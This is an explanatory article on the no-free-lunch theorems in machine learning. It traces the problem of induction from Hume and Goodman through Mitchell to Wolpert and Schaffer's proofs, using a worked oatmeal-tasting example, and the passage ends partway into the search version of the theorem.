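# No-free-lunch theorems and why every learner needs an inductive bias

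## Why examples alone do not settle the next case (1739 to 1980)

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program receives examples with the right answers attached and must then give answers for cases outside those examples. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems for supervised learning in the 1990s. Roughly, they mean that every learning method does equally well on new cases when averaged over all the problems it might face. A method that succeeds on real problems must therefore owe its success partly to assumptions that did not come from the examples. These assumptions are usually called inductive bias. Philosophers had reached much the same conclusion long before computers existed, and in 1980 a computer scientist restated it for learning programs.

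### A task with eight inputs

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses a task small enough to write out in full. The task is to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three features that can be checked before trying it: whether it is hot or cold, whether its colour is bright or dull, and whether it reeks. Three features with two values each give 2³ = 8 possible inputs, and each input has a label, "tasty" or "not tasty". If the three features fully determine the taste, there is one true assignment of labels to the eight inputs, called the target function. It could be any of 2⁸ = 256 functions.

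Suppose the eater has tried six of the eight kinds, with the results below (T for tasty, N for not tasty). These six labelled examples are the training set.

| Temperature | Colour | Reeks | Training label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | dull | no | N | N | N | N | N |
| cold | dull | yes | N | N | N | N | N |
| hot | dull | no | T | T | T | T | T |
| hot | dull | yes | T | T | T | T | T |
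| cold | bright | no | T | T | T | T | T |
| cold | bright | yes | T | T | T | T | T |
| hot | bright | no | untried | T | T | N | N |
| hot | bright | yes | untried | T | N | T | N |

A learner, or learning algorithm, is a rule that takes a training set and returns a function that predicts the label of every input, including the untried ones. Four of the 256 functions agree with all six examples, and the table lists them as A to D. A is "tasty if hot or bright", and D is "tasty if hot or bright but not both".

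A learner's off-training-set error is the share of inputs outside the training examples that it predicts wrongly. If the target function is A, a learner that returns B has an off-training-set error of 1/2, and one that returns D has an error of 1, although D fits every example. The score leaves out the six tried bowls because a lookup table gets those right without being able to predict the rest.

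Most people would probably bet on A. But nothing in the six examples favours A over D, so the bet must rest on something else. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the data equally well.

### Hume's circle

In "Of the inference from the impression to the idea", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume asked how people get from "flame has always come with heat" to "this flame will be hot". Experience supplies only the past pairings. Hume argued that reasoning from these to the new flame requires a further premise, that unobserved instances resemble observed ones. In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson calls this premise the Uniformity Principle and presents Hume's case against it as a dilemma.

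Hume argued that neither pure reasoning nor experience can establish the Uniformity Principle. Pure reasoning can prove something only if its opposite is inconceivable, and anyone can conceive of a change in the course of nature. For example, one can imagine without contradiction that the next loaf of bread will poison the person who eats it. Arguing from experience that nature will probably stay uniform because it has been uniform so far is circular, since every argument from experience to something new already relies on the principle.

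Hume also considered the objection that past loaves nourished because bread has a hidden power to nourish, so the next loaf will have it too. He replied that even if those loaves had such a power, past experience proves at most that they had it at that time. Inferring that a new loaf has it because it looks the same requires the Uniformity Principle again.

Hume thought that custom, a habit of the mind, leads people from seeing a flame to expecting heat, where reasoning cannot. He did not conclude that they should stop expecting flames to be hot. A few sections later, in *Of the probability of causes*, he stated the limit of reasoning in the words that writers on machine learning now like to quote: even after constant conjunction, "we have no reason to draw any inference" about objects beyond those already experienced.

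Philosophers have looked for gaps in the dilemma ever since. Pure reasoning cannot show that the next loaf will nourish, but one possible gap Henderson describes is that it may show this to be very likely. However, any such argument needs a way to weight the possible futures before the evidence comes in, and the later dispute over the no-free-lunch theorems is largely about the choice of weights.

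The oatmeal task rests on an assumption Hume would not have granted. If there is a target function, a second cold, dull bowl must taste like the first. The problem of induction then remains only for new kinds of input, where it is just as hard.

### Goodman's grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) that Hume's missing premise, that the future will resemble the past, does not pick out a prediction even if we accept it, because the future can resemble the past in incompatible ways.

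In Goodman's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out in detail, a researcher has recorded many emeralds, all examined before some time *t* and all green. Goodman defined a new word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. No stone has to change colour to be grue. Every recorded emerald is grue as well as green, so "all emeralds are grue" has exactly as many positive instances as "all emeralds are green", and no more counterexamples. Yet for an emerald first examined after *t*, the "grue" generalisation predicts blue and the "green" one predicts green. One can define any number of such words, each with its own prediction.

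D is the oatmeal version of grue. It agrees with A on every bowl the eater has tried and gives the opposite answer on all the others.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out because its definition mentions a date, since whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words are taken as basic. He introduced a second word, "bleen", which means blue for things examined before *t* and green for all others. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen", which mentions a date. Each pair of words can be defined from the other in the same way, so no rule about the form of a definition can separate the good words from the bad ones.

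Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched because people have used it, or words that cover the same things, in far more past predictions. Entrenchment describes which words people rely on, but like Hume's custom, it gives no assurance that predictions using those words will come true.

Sometimes the contrived generalisation fits the next case. Slides from the Oxford Philosophical Society use the gas xenon as an example. Call a sample "inertactive" if it fails to react in a test before 23 March 1962, or reacts in a test on or after that date. All the xenon tested before that date was both inert and inertactive. On the evening of 23 March 1962, the chemist Neil Bartlett got xenon to react with platinum hexafluoride. No chemist had grounds for singling out that date in advance, but the earlier tests had fitted "all xenon is inert" and "all xenon is inertactive" equally well.

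### Mitchell's learner without a bias

Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, brought the problem into machine learning in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) quotes his definition of a bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another "other than strict consistency with the instances". Mitchell considers what a learner could do with consistency alone.

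Such a learner starts with every possible function, which for the oatmeal means all 256. Each example eliminates the functions that disagree with it. The first leaves 128, because half of all functions give that bowl that label. The second leaves 64, and after six examples 4 are left. The learner has to keep all four, because any reason to drop one would have to come from outside the data, which would make it a bias.

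Now it must label the hot, bright bowl that does not reek. A and B label it tasty, C and D label it not tasty, and the vote is a tie. The vote would tie whatever labels the table contained. Flipping a surviving function's label on one untried input gives another function that still agrees with every training example, so it survives too. The survivors therefore form pairs that disagree only on that input, and this works for every untried input. With *N* inputs in all and *n* of them in the training set, 2^(*N*−*n*) functions survive, and exactly half of them give each label to any input outside the training set.

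More examples do not help with the inputs that remain unseen. Ten two-way features make 1,024 possible inputs. After the learner has seen the correct yes-or-no answers for 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ functions (about 16.8 million) still fit the examples, and for each of the remaining 24 inputs, half of those functions answer yes and half answer no. The learner can break the tie for an input only by seeing its answer, which leaves nothing to predict. A learner with no preference among these functions can therefore only memorise. *Limitations*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's online textbook at artint.info, describes the result as one stored bit per possible input, with the training examples fixing some of the bits and leaving the rest free.

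If the learner breaks the tie by picking a survivor at random, its prediction is a coin toss. If it takes the first survivor on a list, the order of the list is a bias. If it gives some votes more weight than others, the weights are a bias too.

### Restriction and preference

Dietterich's *Machine Learning*, a later review of the field, starts from the same point, that the label of one input carries no information about the label of any other. It then describes two general forms of assumption that supply the missing information. A restriction bias excludes some functions altogether, and those that remain form the hypothesis class, the set from which a learner may choose its answer. A preference bias admits all the functions but ranks some below others.

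A linear classifier is an example of restriction. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and labels the bowl "tasty" if the total reaches a threshold. Only 104 of the 256 oatmeal functions have this form. With the training set in the table, the restriction settles both open cases. A bowl with none of the features is not tasty, so the threshold is above zero. The weights for heat and brightness each reach the threshold alone, so their sum must exceed it. Similar arithmetic covers the bowl that also reeks. The learner returns A, because B, C and D are not linear.

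If the target is D, this learner gets both remaining bowls wrong, and more examples cannot correct it, because once a hot, bright bowl tastes bad, no function in the hypothesis class fits the data. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, called this a fundamental difficulty of the methods of the time and proposed programs that could extend their own language for describing concepts. A restriction can also be too loose. If all six bowls had tasted bad, all four surviving functions would have been linear, and the learner would have needed some other basis for choosing between them. Riddle (1999), in lecture notes on decision trees, mentions a learner with both kinds of bias. It can return only linear functions, and its procedure for tuning the weights favors some of them over others.

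Fitting a curve to measurements shows how a bias can work as a preference. Suppose the measurements at *x* = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The straight line *y* = *x* passes through all four points. So does *y* = *x* + 10 sin(π*x*), because the sine is zero at every whole number. At *x* = 1.5, the line predicts 1.5 and the wavy curve predicts −8.5. A learner that prefers smooth curves returns the line. One common measure of roughness is the integral of the squared second derivative. Between 0 and 3, it is zero for the line and about 14,600 for the wavy curve.

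The learner can still choose the wavy curve, however. If a fifth measurement at 1.5 came out at −8.5, the line would no longer fit, and the learner would move to a rougher curve that did. A learner that can return only straight lines could not fit the new point. This is the main advantage of preference over restriction, though a preference can also mislead for as long as more than one curve fits the data. *Gaussian Process Regression*, a textbook chapter on a widely used method of fitting curves, rates that method as almost unbeatable where the true relation is fairly smooth and the measurements are not too noisy. The method's success therefore depends on what the world is like, which is consistent with Hume's argument.

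Both kinds of bias also depend on how one describes the inputs, which is Goodman's point again. Call a bowl "mixed" if it is hot or bright but not both, and describe each bowl by whether it is mixed, whether it is bright and whether it reeks. These features distinguish the same eight kinds of bowl. D is now "tasty if mixed", while A is "tasty if mixed or bright". Given the same six bowls, a learner that returns the function with the shortest description would have chosen A before and chooses D now. D is also linear in the new features, so the linear classifier no longer settles the choice. We can't reject "mixed" as an artificial compound of hot and bright, because "hot" is equally a compound of the new features: a bowl is hot if it is mixed or bright but not both.

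Poole and Mackworth work through a similar case with three variables. They are not much troubled by it, because they think language has evolved to be useful and people often choose a representation of their data to make learning work. This is a sensible reason to trust familiar features, and it is close to Goodman's idea of entrenchment. But it does not answer Hume's question, since past usefulness is another regularity that might not continue.

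None of these arguments compares one learner with another. Hume and Goodman wrote about evidence and the people who reason from it. Mitchell's count is exact, but it covers only the learner with no bias and leaves open whether some biases do better than others across the possible target functions. Deriving expected error from a tie between functions also requires assigning each function a probability. Martin Sewell's website *No Free Lunch Theorems* places Hume, Mitchell, Schaffer and Wolpert in one line of increasing rigour. Schaffer and Wolpert turned the informal point into theorems about the off-training-set error of every learner.

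## What Wolpert and Schaffer proved (1992 to 1996)

Wolpert proved in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* (1992) that reasoning alone cannot justify any link between how well a learner reproduces its training set and how well it predicts other inputs. The following year Schaffer published experiments that cast doubt on the standard advice to penalise complicated functions and to choose between learners by testing them on held-out data. Wolpert proved in *On Overfitting Avoidance as Bias* (1993) that Schaffer's doubts were sound, though he thought some of the experiments needed careful interpretation.

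Schaffer then presented the result as a conservation law in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994). Wolpert published his full treatment in 1996 as two consecutive papers in *Neural Computation*. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* covers the comparisons in which all learners tie, and *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* covers those in which they do not. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that Wolpert credited the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler.

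### The statement

The simplest version has no noise. There are *N* possible inputs and *k* possible labels, both finite, so there are *k*^*N* possible target functions. The training set consists of *n* different inputs with their true labels, where *n* is smaller than *N*. Zero-one loss is 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one, so off-training-set error is the fraction of the *N* − *n* unseen inputs that the learner labels wrongly.

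The theorem is that, averaged over all *k*^*N* target functions, weighted equally, every learner has an off-training-set error of exactly 1 − 1/*k*. This is the same as the error from random guessing, which is 1/2 with two labels and 9/10 with ten, as in reading handwritten digits. A learner here is any rule for getting from a training set to a function, including the most refined statistical method, a rule that always answers "tasty", and a rule that goes against the data.

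### The proof by counting

For a given training set, each of the *N* − *n* untried inputs can still have any of the *k* labels, so *k*^(*N*−*n*) target functions agree with the training set. The learner receives only the training set, so it returns the same function whichever of these targets is the true one.

For any untried input, we can sort the surviving functions into groups whose members agree everywhere except at that input. Each group has *k* members, one for each possible label. The learner's prediction at that input is right for one member of each group and wrong for the other *k* − 1, so its average error there is (*k* − 1)/*k*, or 1 − 1/*k*. This is true of every untried input, so the average error across all of them is also 1 − 1/*k*.

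The argument so far assumed one set of training labels. There are *k*^*n* ways to label the *n* training inputs, but the same number of target functions match each labeling, and the average error is the same for each. The average over all *k*^*N* target functions is therefore also the same, which completes the proof.

Mitchell's 1980 argument used the same pairing of functions, but it covered only a learner that gives one vote to each function consistent with the training data. Wolpert and Schaffer's results apply however the learner weighs the evidence.

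The count gives the full distribution of mistakes as well as the average. If there are two labels and *u* untried inputs, every learner makes exactly *j* mistakes on as many surviving functions as there are ways to choose *j* inputs from *u*. In the earlier case of ten two-way features with 24 unseen inputs, every learner gets all 24 right on exactly one of the 16.8 million surviving functions, and at least 18 right on 190,051 of them, or 1.1%. Changing the method can change which functions it does well on, but not how many.

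### Two opposed learners

Four functions, A to D, fit all six bowls of oatmeal the eater had tried. A labels both untried bowls tasty, B and C each label one tasty, and D labels neither tasty. The table gives the off-training-set error for each pair of returned function and possible target.

| Learner returns | Target is A | Target is B | Target is C | Target is D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
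| A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| D | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Every row contains one 0, two halves and one 1.

Two learners can make opposite predictions for every untried bowl. The majority learner predicts whichever taste was more common among the tried bowls, and the contrary learner predicts the less common taste. (If the tastes are equally common, the majority learner predicts "tasty" and the contrary learner "not tasty".) Four of the six tried bowls were tasty, so the majority learner returns A and the contrary learner returns D. If the target is A, the majority learner is right about both remaining bowls and the contrary learner about neither. If the target is D, the reverse is true. If it is B or C, each learner is right about one bowl.

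The six tried bowls have 64 possible sets of results, and each leaves four functions that divide in this way. Across all 256 target functions, the majority learner therefore wins on 64, the contrary learner wins on 64, and they tie on 128. Every function counts equally, even those where the contrary learner's win looks absurd. The function on which all six tried bowls are tasty and the other two are not counts as much as the one on which all eight are tasty.

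The same tie holds when the task is to predict a sequence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who guesses each morning whether that day's oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible guessing rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. A rule that predicts a third bad bowl after two bad ones therefore makes as many mistakes across the eight histories as a rule that predicts a good one.

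### Noisy labels and the conservation law

So far, we have assumed that any two cold, dull bowls taste the same. In real data, identical inputs often have different labels. For example, two patients with identical test results may have different illnesses. Schaffer and Wolpert both proved versions of their results that allow for this.

*Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio* (Harris, 2001) formally states a corollary of Schaffer's law for two labels. A learning situation has three parts: a finite set of inputs, the probability that each input occurs, and the probability that each input's label is "tasty". If the inputs and their probabilities of occurring stay fixed while the probabilities of "tasty" range over all values from 0 to 1, the difference between any two learners' accuracy on unseen inputs adds up to zero. The only condition is that the training set has fewer examples than there are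 inputs that can occur, so that at least one input is always unseen.

The proof resembles the counting argument but uses an integral instead of a count. Let *v* be the chance that an untried kind of bowl is tasty. The probability of getting any particular training set depends on the chances for the bowls in it and not on *v*, so the training set gives no information about *v*. If the learner predicts "tasty", it is wrong with probability 1 − *v*, which averages 1/2 over all values of *v* from 0 to 1. If it predicts "not tasty", it is wrong with probability *v*, which also averages 1/2.

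Schaffer measured performance relative to random guessing, so a learner scores above zero when it does better than chance and below zero when it does worse. On this scale, every learner's total over all learning situations is zero. Schaffer concluded that positive performance in some situations must be balanced by equal negative performance in others, and called generalisation "a zero-sum enterprise". In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) quoted the phrase and accepted the mathematics, but disputed that the sum matters in a universe that is not uniformly random.

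The restriction to unseen inputs matters more when there is noise. Suppose the eater has tried one hot, dull bowl and liked it. If every chance of "tasty" from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next hot, dull bowl will be tasty is 2/3. A learner that predicts "tasty" for it will be wrong a third of the time, and one that predicts "not tasty" will be wrong two thirds of the time. So even under the uniform average, experience helps with inputs that come up again, and learners tie only on inputs that have never come up.

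Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that most learning theory scores a learner on all inputs, including those in the training set. They doubt that Wolpert's measure, off-training-set error, is clearly better when labels are noisy. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2023), Wolpert treats this measure as a tool for separating a learner's ability to recall examples from its ability to go beyond them, and calls it neither a right nor a wrong way to measure performance.

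### Performance as alignment

The uniform average is one special case of a formula that holds for any distribution over target functions. Let *d* be the training set, *h* a function the learner might return, and *f* a possible target. Then

expected error = the sum, over all *h* and *f*, of P(*h* | *d*) × P(*f* | *d*) × C(*f*, *h*, *d*).

P(*h* | *d*) is the probability that the learner returns *h* after receiving *d*. For most learners it is 1 for one function and 0 for the rest. P(*f* | *d*) is the probability that *f* is the target, given *d*. C(*f*, *h*, *d*) is the off-training-set error of *h* when the target is *f*. The two probabilities multiply because the learner receives only the data, so once *d* is fixed, what it returns does not depend on the target.

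The table above gives the error, C, for the four surviving oatmeal functions. Suppose that, in the eater's world, the six results make function A 60% likely, function B 20%, and functions C and D 10% each. A learner that returns A has an expected error of 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25. One that returns D has an expected error of 0.75. If all four functions were equally likely, both learners would have an expected error of 1/2, as the theorem requires.

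Mathematicians call a sum of this form an inner product, and it measures how well two lists of numbers match. The two lists here fully describe the learner and the world, respectively. Wolpert had this formula in 1992, and called the inner product "non-Euclidean" because the table of errors sits between the two lists in the formula. A learner succeeds to the extent that its list matches the world's, so no property of the learner's list alone can make it good.

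Alignment does not mean that the lists should be equal. A learner that picked A, B, C and D at random with the world's probabilities of 60, 20, 10 and 10% would have an expected error of 0.37, compared with 0.25 for always returning A. *Off-Training-Set Error for the Gibbs and the Bayes Optimal Generalizers* (Grossman, Knill and Wolpert, 1995) compared these two strategies. A Gibbs learner picks a function at random according to its probability given the data, and a Bayes-optimal learner makes the predictions with the lowest expected loss. Both have the correct prior (a prior is a probability distribution over target functions, fixed before any data come in).

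Grossman and colleagues found that even with the correct prior, off-training-set error can rise as the training set grows. Suppose there are two kinds of bowl. One turns up 90% of the time, and the learner rightly knows that it is tasty. The other turns up 10% of the time and is equally likely to be tasty or not. With no examples, the expected error is 0.1 × 1/2, or 0.05. After one example, the learner has probably seen the first kind, so it is tested only on the second, and the expected error is 0.9 × 1/2, or 0.45. The test has become harder because it excludes inputs the learner has already seen. Grossman and colleagues proved that for both learners this cannot happen when all inputs are equally likely to turn up, at least under zero-one loss.

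### Cross-validation against anti-cross-validation

Practitioners usually choose a learner by testing several and keeping the one that does best, rather than by thinking about distributions over target functions. In cross-validation, they divide the training set into parts, train each candidate on all the parts but one, and measure its error on the part held out. They repeat this with each part held out in turn, then pick the candidate with the lowest error and retrain it on the whole training set. This seems to avoid the theorem, because the choice of learner now depends on the data.

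In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) compares cross-validation with its opposite. He describes two scientists with the same list of favourite learners. One chooses from the list by cross-validation, and the other by anti-cross-validation, which runs the same tests but picks the candidate with the highest error. Since the list is fixed, each scientist's method is a rule that turns a training set into a function, which makes it a learner in the sense of the theorem. The two methods therefore perform equally well on average over all target functions.

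The oatmeal example shows why cross-validation doesn't get around the theorems. Suppose the candidates are the majority learner and the contrary learner, and each of the six bowls is held out in turn. When a tasty bowl is held out, three of the other five are tasty, so the majority learner gets it right. When a bad bowl is held out, four of the other five are tasty, so the majority learner gets it wrong. Its cross-validation error is therefore 2/6, and the contrary learner's is 4/6. Cross-validation picks the majority learner and ends up with A, while anti-cross-validation picks the contrary learner and ends up with D. As the table shows, A and D tie over the four possible targets. The held-out tests used only the six bowls the eater had already tried, so their results would have been the same whatever the other two tasted like.

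Anyone who relies on cross-validation assumes that a learner's success on held-out examples will carry over to inputs outside the training set. Hume found the same kind of premise missing from the inference that bread will nourish us because it has before. Wolpert sees this assumption in the scientific method too, since scientists judge theories by experiments done after the theories were proposed. In his 2020 chapter, he imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each design methods for solving problems, and supposes that Smith's have mostly done better. The theorem implies that Jones will do better from now on in as many possible worlds as Smith will.

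Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, and admits that it is difficult to produce target functions on which it beats cross-validation. But he claims that the preference for cross-validation rests on an assumption nobody has managed to write down. The assumption must concern the list of candidates as well as the world, because even if the target is certainly A, cross-validation goes wrong whenever the candidate that does better on the held-out bowls returns D.

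The main theorem averages over targets. In a 1995 working paper, whose contents became the two 1996 papers, Wolpert instead averaged over the functions that learners return and obtained more surprising results, which hold for every prior. From them he derived that cross-validation has no justification as a Bayesian procedure, and that anti-cross-validation is the better choice under one natural restriction on the class of learners.

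In *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, printed directly after Wolpert's pair of papers, Zhu and Rohwer (1996) used numerical examples to argue that cross-validation, like any other algorithm, cannot be good for every prior, although many people had thought it was an exception. Goutte (1997) replied in *Note on Free Lunches and Cross-Validation* that a stricter use of cross-validation gives the expected results on simple examples.

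### Averaging over priors

Wolpert accepts the objection that target functions are not all equally likely in the real world, but he argues that this alone does not help anyone choose a learner, because different non-uniform priors favour different learners.

For example, the oatmeal probabilities favoured A, so returning A had a much lower expected error than returning D. If we exchange the probabilities of A and D, and those of B and C, then D has 60% and C has 20%, and the two expected errors swap too. Every distribution that favours A over D has a mirror image that favours D over A by the same amount.

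The general theorem averages over all priors, weighting them equally. With 256 target functions, a prior is a list of 256 non-negative numbers that add up to 1. By symmetry, the average probability of each target function across all such lists is 1/256. Before any bowl is tried, a learner's expected error under a given prior is the sum, over the target functions, of each function's probability times the learner's error on it. Averaging this sum over the priors replaces each probability with its average, 1/256. The result is the uniform average over target functions, on which all learners tie.

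Wolpert regards this, rather than the impossibility of learning under a uniform prior, as the main message of the theorems. Justifying a preference for one learner requires saying how the world is non-uniform, not just showing that it is.

The proof also shows how close the new theorem is to the old one. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, objects that giving equal weight to all priors amounts to a uniform prior over the priors themselves. If an event has an unknown probability, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then the overall probability of the event is 1/2, just as it would be under a uniform prior from the start. This is mathematically correct, and the proof relies on it. Whether it undermines the theorem depends on whether one reads the average as a belief about the world or as a way of counting. Wolpert insists it is a way of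 counting, and the dispute continued after the 1990s.

### What the proof uses

The counting proof assumes little about the learner. It holds whether or not the learner fits its training examples or makes random choices, and however long it runs. Some inputs may also be more likely than others, as long as at least one input that can occur remains unseen. But the proof does depend on several assumptions about the set-up.

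The learner must have no access to the target except through the data. Schurz calls such methods "non-clairvoyant". The data must also give no information about the target's values at untried inputs. Wolpert assumes that the labels in the training set do not depend on those values, and calls such data "vertical". The choice of which inputs to try must not depend on them either. Suppose a cook who knows all eight tastes chooses the six bowls to try so that, whenever possible, the two left over are tasty. At least two bowls are tasty under 247 of the 256 target functions, so a learner that always predicts "tasty" would get both untried bowls right on all 247 and easily beat its rivals on average.

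The last requirement concerns the loss function, which Schurz calls homogeneous if, for each possible loss value, the number of true labels that lead to that value is the same for every prediction. Zero-one loss is homogeneous because, whatever the learner predicts, one label gives a loss of 0 and the other *k* − 1 give a loss of 1. When the loss function is homogeneous, every learner has the same distribution of losses as well as the same average.

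Some losses meet only a weaker condition. Suppose the true label is 0 or 1, the learner may predict any number in between, and the loss is the distance between the prediction and the label. A prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1 if the label is 1 and 0.9 if it is 0, which averages to 1/2. A prediction of 0.5 has the same average, but its loss is 1/2 for either label, so it never does very badly or very well.

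### Distinctions that do exist

With squared error, the averages are no longer equal. Suppose the eater now rates each bowl 0, 1 or 2, and the error of a prediction is the square of its distance from the true rating.

| Prediction for an untried bowl | True rating 0 | True rating 1 | True rating 2 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5/3 |
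| 0 or 2, by coin toss | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5/3 |

Predicting 1 has the lowest average squared error, because 1 is never far from the true rating. Its expected squared error is exactly one point lower than the coin toss's whatever the true rating is, so it beats the coin toss under every prior. More generally, replacing a learner's random predictions with their average never raises the expected squared error, whatever the true rating is.

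These advantages are real, but they don't come from learning, since a learner that predicts 1 for every untried bowl needs no training examples. Under the uniform average, a learner's expected squared error depends only on how often it predicts each value, not on which data led to those predictions. This fits a result in Wolpert's working paper that, even for squared error, every learner is equivalent on average to its own "randomized" version, so its use of the data still has no first-principles justification in terms of average error.

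Even under zero-one loss, learners can also differ when they are compared one target at a time. Suppose there are only two kinds of bowl. The eater tries one, chosen at random, and must predict how the other tastes. The copying learner predicts that the second bowl will taste like the first. The optimistic learner always predicts "tasty".

| Taste of the two kinds | Error of the copying learner | Error of the optimistic learner |
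|---|---|---|
| both tasty | 0 | 0 |
| both not tasty | 0 | 1 |
| only the first tasty | 1 | 1/2 |
| only the second tasty | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two learners' averages tie, as they must, but the copying learner wins by a full point on one target, while the optimistic learner wins by half a point on each of two. Wolpert's statement that each of two learners beats the other on "as many" targets therefore holds only if the wins are weighted by their size. Someone who chooses the optimistic learner here risks scoring a full point less than the copying learner would have, whereas someone who chooses the copying learner can fall behind by at most half a point.

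Wolpert suggested that cross-validation might have an advantage of this sort over anti-cross-validation. The two-bowl case gives some reason for caution, because it shows that such comparisons do not always rank learners consistently. A reversing learner predicts that the second bowl will taste unlike the first. By the same measure, the optimistic learner has the edge over the reversing learner, since the optimistic learner can win by a full point and lose by only half a point. Yet the copying and reversing learners are even, each winning by a full point on two targets. In his 2020 chapter, Wolpert still described it as speculation that head-to-head differences might one day explain why cross-validation deserves its popularity.

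## The dispute over averaging across all problems (1995 to 2005)

The theorems give every target function the same weight, and critics soon objected that real problems are not all equally likely. Rao, Gordon and Spears pointed out in 1995 that Schaffer's law sums performance over all targets without regard to how likely each one is. They proposed weighting each target by its probability and called the result expected generalisation performance. All learners still tie on this measure if the probabilities have certain symmetries, but the three researchers saw no reason to assume in advance that our universe has them.

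Webb (1996), in *The Law of Conservation of Generalization Performance*, argued that real tasks are special because people make them. People choose features that they expect to be related to the label in ways the available learners can express. Few researchers would worry if a learner failed to predict the output of a random number generator, or the number of missing entries in each record when it had no way to test whether an entry was missing. A knowledgeable user would not have set either of these tasks, which are Webb's examples. This probably explains part of the success of machine learning, but some of the credit then belongs to the people who chose the features, and they learned by induction which things tend to occur together.

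### What equal weights assume

Giving all targets equal weight amounts to tossing a fair coin for the label of each input. Suppose ten yes-or-no features distinguish 1,024 kinds of bowl, and the eater has tried 1,000 kinds and liked them all. Under equal weights, the chance that the next kind is tasty is still 1/2. If the eater had instead started by treating every number of tasty kinds from 0 to 1,024 as equally likely, the chance would now be 1,001/1,002.

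Equal weights also favor some overall proportions over others. About 99.9% of the functions on 1,024 inputs label between 45% and 55% of the kinds as tasty. The functions that label nearly every kind as tasty therefore have almost no weight together before the first breakfast.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald concluded that averaging uniformly over all problems means assuming that learning is impossible, because the seen labels then carry no information about the unseen ones. Rao and colleagues wrote that this equal weighting defines "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

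The observation is much older than machine learning. George Boole noted in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, the balls already drawn do not affect what to expect from the next. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected the corresponding rule of inference in 1950 because under it experience would never influence expectations. Schurz later described people who believe in the uniform distribution as strongly biased. If they apply it to infinite sequences of two outcomes, they must be certain that each outcome will turn up half the time in the long run and that no computer program could generate the sequence.

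One defence was that the tie does not require exactly equal weights. Wolpert had proved that it also holds under some other distributions, as had Rao and colleagues. But it does not hold under all of them, so the suspicion remains that the distributions that preserve it are the ones that make learning hard.

### Who has to justify the weights

Wolpert had anticipated the objection. In 1992 he wrote of a "maximum-entropy universe" and argued that since reasoning alone cannot rule one out, it cannot show how to generalise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this argument, which shows that all learners might be equally good, but they note that his 1996 paper makes the stronger claim that all learners are equally good.

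Wolpert treats the uniform average as a tool for comparing learners. He wrote in 1996 that he was not claiming that all algorithms are equivalent in practice, and in his 2020 chapter he denies that the theorems advocate a uniform distribution. Since learners also tie on average over all priors, he argues that anyone who wants to justify a learner formally must show that the real distribution is one on which it beats chance.

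Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it curious that the critics accepted this burden. They think the critics should have asked Wolpert to justify his own distribution. Rao and colleagues conjectured that our world has strong regularities and left it to physicists to confirm them. Giraud-Carrier and Provost (2005) proposed a "weak assumption of machine learning", which is that the process that supplies learning problems is non-uniform. Wolpert could agree with both, because he had said himself that non-uniformity is why some algorithms do better in the real world.

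Sterkenburg and Grünwald also doubt that a probability distribution over learning problems means much. It could express someone's degrees of belief, but philosophers and statisticians long ago stopped treating the uniform distribution as the neutral choice for those. Wolpert seems to have meant a physical distribution, because he suggested that someone with enough knowledge of physics and human psychology could calculate it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to believe that the universe has such a distribution, let alone a uniform one.

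This criticism succeeds against the claim that all learners are equivalent, because that claim depends on the weights. It does not support the claim that some learner works on every problem. Against that claim, Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a weaker statement that needs no weights. For every learner that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. To prove this for two labels, they use the fact that a learner's errors average 1/2 over all targets, so its error is at least 1/2 on at least one target. A second learner that ignores the data and always returns that target makes no mistakes there. This proof uses the average only as a way of counting, which is how Wolpert wanted people to read the average.

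### The theorem for search

The dispute reached a much larger audience through a companion result about search. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) considered programs that look for the best point in a finite space, such as the shortest route through a set of cities. The program evaluates one point, uses the result to choose the next, and repeats. Its score can be any quantity computed from the values it has found, such as the best so far. They measured a program's effort by the number of different points it evaluated, ignoring repeat visits and computing time.

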